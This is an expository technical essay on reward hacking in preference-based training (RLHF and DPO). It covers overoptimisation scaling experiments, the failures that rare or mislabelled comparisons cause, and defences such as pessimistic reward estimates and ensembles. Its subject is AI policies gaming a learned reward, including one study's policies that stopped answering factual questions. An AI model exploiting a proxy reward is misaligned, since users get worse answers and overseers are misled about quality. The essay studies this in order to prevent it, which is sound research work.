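# Robust reward estimates and revised preference labels as defences against reward hacking

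## How a reward is learned from preferences and then exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it because many qualities people want in a response, such as tact, are hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognise when comparing two responses. They fit a reward model to these judgements, which gives any response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the score is only an estimate of what people would prefer, training can raise it without making the responses better. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

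One family of defences trains the language model to maximise a deliberately low estimate of the reward, or the worst reward that still fits the data, so that a response with little evidence behind it cannot score highly by luck. Another family changes the preference labels during training so that the model learns less from untrustworthy comparisons. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) combines both in an algorithm called POWER-DL.

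RLHF is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it after instruction tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and before reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training is used for tasks that no program can check, so its reward is at best a stand-in for the real goal.

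### From one comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

An annotator compares two responses, $y^0$ and $y^1$, to a prompt $x$. The preference label $l$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $y^1$ and 0 otherwise. It does not record why the annotator chose as they did or how close the choice was.

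To get from such labels to a score, most methods assume that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that people's choices follow it imperfectly. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact:

$$P(l=1) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y^1) - r^*(x,y^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If the reward of $y^1$ is one unit higher, it wins about 73% of comparisons, and if it is two units higher, about 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, so a reward's absolute level cannot be learned from comparisons.

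The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, $\hat r(x,y)$. Training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = \hat r(x,y^1) - \hat r(x,y^0).$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - l$, the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose annotators judge the same pair 100 times and choose $y^1$ in 73 of them. The average slope is zero when the predicted probability is 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. If they judge the pair only once and choose $y^1$, the label is 1. The predicted probability is always below 1, so the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens. In practice, limited training time and the influence of other examples restrain the gap,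 but the loss has no term that marks a single judgement as weaker evidence than a hundred.

### From the reward to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi(y|x)$: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. It starts as a copy of the initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually been through instruction tuning already. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

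$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats, and the number $\beta$ sets its price. Developers include it because the reward model is most accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and the initial model produces such responses.

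Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors for the classic version of this pipeline, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. They then optimised the policy on 31,000 more prompts with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Labellers preferred responses from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

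Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the objective above:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the initial probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward. Take two responses that are equally likely at first and differ by one unit of reward. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, so with a weak penalty a modest error in the reward is enough to decide the policy's behaviour.

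The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only their difference. It cancels. Putting what remains into the cross-entropy loss, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, leaves a loss in the policy alone:

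$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was in the initial model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher. Errors in the labels now change the policy directly, rather than passing through a separate reward model that somebody could inspect or correct.

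### Coverage

A learned reward is more trustworthy for responses that annotators have compared often. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the responses in the dataset. A policy that answers only A or B gives responses that annotators have judged many times. But a policy that answers C 60% of the time gives it 60 times as often as it appears in the dataset, so the policy's apparent quality rests largely on very few judgements. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use this ratio to define coverage. A dataset covers a policy well if no response is much more probable under the policy than in the data.

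The KL penalty instead controls the policy's distance from the initial model, but the dataset may have come from other models. If the initial model gave A, B and C a third each, raising C to 60% and lowering A and B to 20% each would produce a divergence of only about 0.15 nats, even though the data hardly cover C. Even when the data do come from the initial model, a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. Under the bound that Song and colleagues derive, a policy within one nat of the initial model could give 10% of its probability to a response that the initial model would produce about once in 220,000 attempts.

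They also proved that DPO needs better data coverage than RLHF. RLHF samples from the policy as it trains, so the penalty applies to the responses the policy currently produces. DPO evaluates only the responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to responses outside it without the loss reflecting the change. To be guaranteed to reach the best policy, DPO needs data that covers every possible policy, whereas RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the initial model.

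### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring reward hacking takes many human judgements, because people have to check how good the responses really are at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against these models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this kind of design uses smaller learned models to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a learned model to capture in full.

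At first the learned score and the gold score rose together. Then they parted: the learned score kept climbing while the gold score reached a peak and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' d) \quad\text{or}\quad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d).$$

The left-hand formula describes best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The right-hand formula describes reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model ($\beta'$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty). For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta')$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

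Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score it reached at a given divergence. The authors suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes or randomness, so reward hacking can occur even when every label is correct. A finite set of comparisons and an imperfect model are enough, because optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the data, where the learned score is unreliable. The gold score would not have fallen if the learned score had differed from it only by independent, normally distributed error. Selecting on the learned score would then have raised both scores, but the gold score more slowly.

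DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the initial model. With a weak KL constraint, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

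*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, autumn 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and 500 times as much data raises that square root by only 40%. In the paper's theory, the data or the KL budget, whichever is more limiting, sets a ceiling on the gain, so a larger KL budget doesn't help without many more comparisons.

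Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and found that the gold score levelled off, whereas Gao and colleagues had seen it collapse. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the learned score had no counterpart in the gold score, but the gold score had hardly fallen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, and the gold score did fall more in a run with a looser one. Behaviour still changed substantially while the gold score stayed nearly flat. In policies trained against one reward model, the share of plain factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% and 21% to 67% and 98%, typically because the policies explained how to look the answer up instead.

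### Three sources of error

An error in the reward does harm only if it changes how responses are ranked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. This reward still ranks all responses correctly, so optimising it is safe. Three kinds of error in human comparisons do change the ranking, and they need different remedies.

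**Chance errors in rarely compared pairs.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels are random but favour the better response. If one response is worse by one unit of reward, a single judgement will still favour it 27% of the time. The chance that the majority is wrong falls to 18% with three judgements and about 7% with nine. These errors occur even when annotators make no mistakes, and more comparisons of the same pair reduce them. When comparisons are few, a policy may adopt a poor response that won by chance or abandon a good one that lost by chance, which Rashidinejad and Tian call Type I and Type II reward hacking.

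**Labels recorded wrongly.** An annotator may misread a response or click the wrong button, so the dataset records the opposite of what that person would have chosen on reflection. Collecting more data of the same quality does not remove this error. If a fifth of all labels are flipped at random, the estimate of a true reward gap of one unit converges to about 0.57 as comparisons are added. Random flips at this rate still leave the responses in the right order, but flips concentrated on one kind of pair can reverse it.

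Disagreement between labellers does not show how common such mistakes are. In the data behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Random variation in their choices would produce the same figure even if nobody made a mistake, provided the two summaries in every pair differed by about 1.6 units of reward. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%.

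If most annotators favour a feature unrelated to quality, such as length, the bias runs through the whole dataset. The labels are consistent and plentiful, but the reward model that fits them best is wrong, and repeated comparisons only increase confidence in the wrong estimate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and that asking the same labellers to judge the result will not expose this. Gao and colleagues named the gap between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their experiment. Their labels could not be biased in this way because the gold model that supplied them also defined the truth.

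## Two errors that rare comparisons cause

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show how much harm a single unlucky comparison can do, using a problem small enough to solve by hand. The problem has three options and no prompts. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once.

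Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 should beat option 2 in about 731 of the thousand comparisons. In 95% of such datasets, the number of wins lies between about 703 and 759. The fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so it lies between about 0.86 and 1.15, close to the true gap of 1.

The true gap between options 1 and 3 is also 1, so option 3 wins their only comparison with probability $\sigma(0-1) = 1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. Suppose it does. The only term in the loss that involves option 3 is then

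$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_3 - \hat r_1).$$

When an annotator judges a pair only once, the chosen option has one win and no losses. The pair's term in the training objective keeps shrinking as the reward gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. If the annotator chose the worse option, the fitted gap is infinite in that option's favour.

A KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward. If the initial policy gives each option a third of the probability, moving all of it to option 3 produces a divergence of $\log 3$, about 1.1 nats. The penalty is never more than $1.1\beta$, so for any $\beta$ the best policy under the fitted reward chooses option 3. Isolated comparisons are common in practice. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that preference datasets often contain just one pair of responses for each prompt.

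### Reward overfitting

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the rewards that minimise the cross-entropy loss. If every pair keeps a fixed share of the dataset, the estimates converge to the true rewards as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 2.2 concerns datasets in which some pairs stay rare. Each of the $n$ comparisons is between options 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$ and between options 1 and 2 otherwise, so the expected number of comparisons between options 1 and 3 is one, however large the dataset.

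The theorem states that for any $n$ above 500 there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09,

$$L(\hat r) - L(r^*) \ge C$$

for any number $C$, however large. Here $L$ is the average loss on new comparisons from the same source. The rare pair occurs exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and option 3 then wins with probability above 0.26. Multiplying the two gives 0.09.

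This is reward overfitting, in which the reward model fits its own data increasingly well while its predictions for new comparisons get worse. It also happens when option 1 wins the single comparison. The fitted model then gives option 3 no chance of winning, though it actually wins 27% of the time, so the loss on new comparisons is again unlimited. But the ranking is correct in this case, so training a policy on it does no harm.

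By Corollary 2.3, a policy that maximises the fitted reward without a KL penalty has a probability of at least 0.09 of earning at least one unit less than the best policy. In this problem, one unit is the full difference between the best and worst options. The probability rises with the number of rare options. If annotators had compared ten poor options with option 1 once each, at least one of the ten would have won with probability 0.96.

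Zhu and colleagues found overfitting in neural networks too. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used a 6-billion-parameter model as the true reward and sampled the labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Under ordinary training, the loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. When they optimised a policy against these reward models, its true reward declined within a few thousand steps. This pattern matches the three-option problem, but the experiment did not isolate rare comparisons as the cause. Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to random variation in the labels and accept that bias may contribute.

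Stopping training early helps, and a proof in the simple setting shows why. After one gradient step from equal rewards, each option's fitted reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If option 3 wins its only comparison, option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a score of 461, while option 3 scores 1 and option 2 scores −462. Option 1, the best option, is still far ahead, and the single comparison dominates only if training continues. But stopping early also puts good options at a disadvantage if they are rarely compared, since an option with one comparison cannot score more than 1.

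### Type I and Type II reward hacking

Rashidinejad and Tian call it Type I reward hacking when a poor, rarely compared option looks better than it is and the trained policy gives it a high probability. Type II reward hacking occurs when a good, rarely compared option looks worse than it is and training makes the initial model worse by moving probability away from that option.

Their examples show that both errors can occur even when rewards are finite. Each option $y$ has a parameter $\theta(y)$ between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\theta(y)}$. No option can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as another, so even the best allowed policy sometimes chooses a poor option. As in Zhu and colleagues' construction, nearly all of the $N$ comparisons are between options 1 and 2, and on average one is between options 1 and 3.

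In the Type I example, option 1 is the only good one, the initial policy is uniform, and option 3 wins its only comparison. In the Type II example, option 3 is the only good one, the initial policy already gives it the highest probability the limits allow, and option 3 loses its only comparison. The table lists each policy's probabilities and its average true reward.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average true reward |
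|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type I: true rewards** | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Initial policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Best allowed policy | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Policy after DPO | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.42 |
| **Type II: true rewards** | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Initial policy, also the best allowed | 21% | 21% | 58% | 0.58 |
| Policy after DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |

DPO improves the policy in the Type I example, but by little more than a third of the available gain. In the Type II example, no gain was available, and a single unlucky label removes the initial policy's entire advantage over choosing at random.

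To keep the calculation short, Rashidinejad and Tian suppose that DPO already has the best values of $\theta(1)$ and $\theta(2)$ and only has to find $\theta(3)$. The relevant part of its loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\theta(3)-1)\big) \ \text{(Type I)} \quad\text{or}\quad -\log\sigma\big(\beta(1-\theta(3))\big) \ \text{(Type II)}.$$

Training pushes $\theta(3)$ up to 1 under the Type I loss, which falls as $\theta(3)$ rises, and down to 0 under the Type II loss, which falls as $\theta(3)$ drops. The coefficient $\beta$ changes how steep the loss is but not where it is lowest.

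### Which methods fail

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several other methods fail in the same way. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target gap. SimPO leaves the initial model out of the loss and uses the average log probability per token. DPO+SFT adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses, and chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the initial model.

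Proposition 1 concerns Type I reward hacking. In some three-option problems with rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's average true reward falls more than 0.15 short of the best allowed policy's with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 0.10. The best options in these problems are well covered, and the best policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is bounded. The result holds for DPO, IPO and SimPO at any setting and with any dataset of at least two comparisons, and for χPO when its coefficient $\beta$ is at most 1/3.

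The proof for χPO uses a variant in which options 1 and 2 are both good and the initial policy is already the best policy allowed. Option 3 is poor but wins its only comparison, and the average true reward drops from 0.84 to 0.67.

Proposition 2 demonstrates Type II with a three-option problem in which the initial policy is already the best allowed, yet training lowers its average true reward by more than 0.1, again with probability at least about 0.10. With at least three comparisons, DPO, DPO+SFT and SimPO fail at every setting, and IPO and χPO fail when their coefficients are at most 1. Most of these methods lose 0.24, as DPO does in the table. The bound is only 0.1 because IPO's fixed target can stop the shift halfway and limit the loss to 0.12.

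The probability in both propositions is calculated by the same multiplication as Zhu and colleagues' 0.09, but without rounding. The rare pair occurs exactly once with probability at least $1/e$, and the worse option then wins with probability $1/(1+e)$.

### Why staying close to the initial model does not help

A harmful policy can be closer to the initial model than the best policy is, because divergence doesn't measure coverage. In the Type I example, the harmful policy that DPO learns is 0.08 nats from the initial model, while the best allowed policy is 0.12 nats away. Any limit on divergence tight enough to exclude the harmful policy would exclude the best one too. The harmful policy in the Type II example is also 0.12 nats from its initial model, so a limit loose enough to allow the best policy in the Type I example would allow this harmful one as well.

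Raising $\beta$ in DPO can make the result worse. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 in the Type I example, and training fits all three parameters. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the policy expresses the same reward gap. The thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 support a gap of one unit, so $\theta(1)$ ends up only 0.1 above $\theta(2)$. The single comparison supports an unlimited gap, so $\theta(3)$ still moves as far from $\theta(1)$ as its bounds allow. If training runs until the loss stops falling, option 3 receives 56% of the probability and option 1 only 23%. The average true reward is then 0.23, below the initial policy's 0.33, although the divergence from the initial policy is only 0.11 nats.

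Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, partly to address this weakness. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument that DPO, by removing the separate reward model, also removes a source of regularisation and may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO's squared error gives the gap a finite target. But the target is the same whether annotators compared a pair once or a thousand times, so IPO still fails in both examples.

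Some evidence suggests a related problem in larger models. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), reasoning models trained with DPO at a higher $\beta$ exploited a reward model faster when training continued online. As $\beta$ rose, a group of reward models also disagreed more about the reasoning models' responses, with the standard deviation of their scores rising from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. The cause is unclear because the paper describes the responses both as further from the reward model's training data and as closer to it.

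### Why the chi-squared result is not a contradiction

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that, given enough comparisons, χPO performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover. Yet χPO fails in Rashidinejad and Tian's Type I variant, even though the data there cover the good options very well.

Both results are correct, because Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in every pair come from the initial policy. In the Type I variant, that policy chooses option 3 about 16% of the time. If it had generated a thousand pairs, about 131 would have compared option 3 with option 1, and the chance of option 3 winning most of those would be negligible. The Type II example would have had about 244 such pairs. The datasets in the examples each contain only one such pair because their pairs did not come from the initial policy.

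The examples also violate a second assumption, that the allowed policies include the one that maximises true reward minus χPO's penalty. The initial policy already favours the good options over the poor ones by the maximum allowed factor of 2.7, and the maximising policy would favour them even more.

Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge in a footnote that their result doesn't contradict the theorem, but they call its assumption about the source of the data restrictive. The counterexample is relevant to the many developers who train on existing datasets whose responses came from other models. A developer who samples new pairs from the initial model comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

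### From three options to language models

The propositions prove that such failures exist, but they don't show that they are common. They also treat each option separately, so a comparison between options 1 and 2 gives no information about option 3. A language model, however, uses the same parameters for every response. If annotators have often rejected answers with invented references, the model can learn to avoid a new answer of that kind even if nobody has compared it with anything. The risk then depends on how often annotators have compared similar responses, and a single unlucky label may have little effect.

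Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse when this works. They model prompts as points in two clusters, with one answer correct for each cluster, and train for a limited number of steps on labels of which a fraction $\epsilon$ are wrong. Errors on new prompts stay rare as long as

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

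where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the points cluster and $N$ is the number of comparisons. With tight clusters and plenty of data, a model can tolerate almost any error rate below one half, because correct labels on similar prompts outvote the wrong ones. Looser clusters require much more data. A similar result holds for labels that are random in the Bradley–Terry sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal representations of statements about a persona did cluster tightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to their group's mean.

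This analysis covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the training data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that RLHF also relies on the reward model generalising to the less familiar responses that the policy produces.

Shared parameters can also spread an error. Huang and colleagues construct a case with only two possible reward functions, which disagree about which of two rare responses is good. The chance that no comparison includes either response doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. When none does, the data fit both functions equally well, and if training selects the wrong one, DPO with a weak penalty gives most of the probability to a worthless response that nobody has judged. Rashidinejad and Tian object that gradient training would not change the parameters of an option that never appears in the data. That is true when every option has its own parameter, as in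 their examples, but in a language model an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

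## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Maximum likelihood gives each response a single score, whether that score is based on one comparison or a thousand. Pessimistic methods also estimate how uncertain each score is, and they lower the more uncertain scores further before optimising the policy. A poor response that won its only comparison then loses much of its unearned advantage.

### Subtracting a confidence width

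Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, took this idea from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed set of past decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, fits the rewards as usual, computes a confidence width for each option and subtracts it. When every option has its own reward, the low estimate for option $a$ is

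$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(a) = \hat r(a) - \frac{w_a}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the total number of comparisons. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues compute $w_a$ from a matrix $L$ with one row and one column per option. The diagonal entry for an option is the share of comparisons that include it. The entry for a pair of options is minus the share that compare those two. Then $w_a$ is the length of the option's column in $(L+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$, where the small number $\epsilon$ keeps the inverse finite.

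Comparisons measure only differences between rewards, so the width also depends on the choice of a reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using whatever is most common in the data. In the three-option problem, that is option 1, which is compared a thousand times with option 2 and once with option 3. The width for each of the other options is then proportional to one over the square root of its number of comparisons with option 1. This is 0.03 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, so the penalty for option 3 is about thirty times as large.

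The general guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, written $\phi(x,y)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's average true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $v$ holds the features of the reference point. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the two responses in each comparison differ along each feature. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the bound gains a small extra term. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They also construct a problem with four options in which ordinary maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 on average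 however much data it has, while the pessimistic version's loss shrinks towards zero as data is added.

The guarantee holds because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest low estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward is among those the confidence widths allow, so every policy's low estimate is at or below its true value. The chosen policy's true value is then at least the low estimate of the best policy, so the loss cannot exceed the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the best policy. Errors on poor options do not affect this bound, since an overestimated option can be chosen only if its low estimate is also high.

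This is why the guarantee needs the data to cover the good option but not the bad ones. The last factor in the bound is the concentrability coefficient, which is large when the best policy relies on features that the data hardly compare. The result also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the algorithm does nearly as well as any policy they cover well.

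The guarantee also needs bounded rewards. If no reward can exceed $M$ in size, then $1/\gamma = 2 + e^{M} + e^{-M}$. This factor is about 5 when $M$ is 1 and about 150 when $M$ is 5. It grows because the logistic function is nearly flat when the gap between two rewards is large, so comparisons there carry little information. Without a bound, an option that won its only comparison has an infinite fitted reward, and subtracting a finite width leaves it infinite. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is why pessimistic maximum likelihood still overoptimised in one of their simulations.

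Subtracting a confidence width from each option separately helps against Type I reward hacking but makes Type II worse. In the Type II example, the good option is the rare one, so it receives the largest deduction on top of its unlucky loss. Using the initial policy as the reference point avoids this. The initial policy's low estimate is then zero, and the algorithm replaces it only with a policy that is at least as good under every reward within the confidence widths.

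### Why the width is hard to compute for a neural network

Counting comparisons doesn't work for a language model, because hardly any response occurs twice. The width has to come from features instead, and a natural set is the numbers that the reward model's network passes to its output layer. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 such features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 4,096 features, $\Sigma$ has about 17 million entries, and a computer can easily invert a matrix of that size.

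But the formula assumes that the features are fixed and that training adjusts only the output layer. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the reward. Treating all 7 billion parameters as uncertain would require a matrix with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. A neural network's rewards also have no built-in bound.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. They suggest the KL penalty as one substitute, but it works only if the comparisons came from something like the initial model.

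### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble estimates the uncertainty by repetition. Developers train several reward models on the same task with different random seeds and measure how much their scores disagree. Where the data settle the score, the members should agree, and elsewhere their answers depend partly on chance. If $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are the members' scores for a response and $\bar R$ is their average, three common rules for combining them are

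$$\bar R, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \bar R - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

The mean is not pessimistic, because if one of five members overestimates a response by 10 units, the mean rises by 2. Taking the minimum excludes that member's score as long as another member gives a sensible one. The variance rule lowers the mean in proportion to the members' disagreement, using a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

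These rules need the members' scores to be on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well that member fits the comparisons, but it can change which member has the lowest score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the rewards for the two responses in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

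In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared the three rules using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Their main runs used an ensemble of five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on responses to 46,000 prompts. They used correct labels in one set of runs and reversed 25% of the labels in another, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

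In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model. Their final gold score was up to about 30% higher with correct labels and up to about 75% higher with reversed ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). With reversed labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and variance rules did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

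Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain the difference. In the PPO runs with reversed labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule and only about 20% under the variance rule. Optimising the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The gains persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

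Coste and colleagues' ensemble members differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Such an ensemble would not expose the unlucky comparison in the three-option problem, because every member would train on option 3's win and rate that option highest. To expose it, the members would need different data. Suppose each of five members trained on its own random sample of the 1,001 comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each sample would omit the unlucky comparison with probability 0.37, so at least one member would miss it with probability 0.90, and the members would then disagree about option 3. Some developers resample in this way, but Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less data made the reward models worse.

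### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters where an ensemble's diversity comes from. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the accuracies of the 25 models varied by about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

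Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to choose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the initial policy's. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for the pretraining ensemble, both using the mean rule. The ranking was similar when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the comparisons used to train the reward models. In reinforcement learning, judging with PaLM 2 also revealed more reward hacking than judging with the larger reward model, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons shares some of the reward models' errors.

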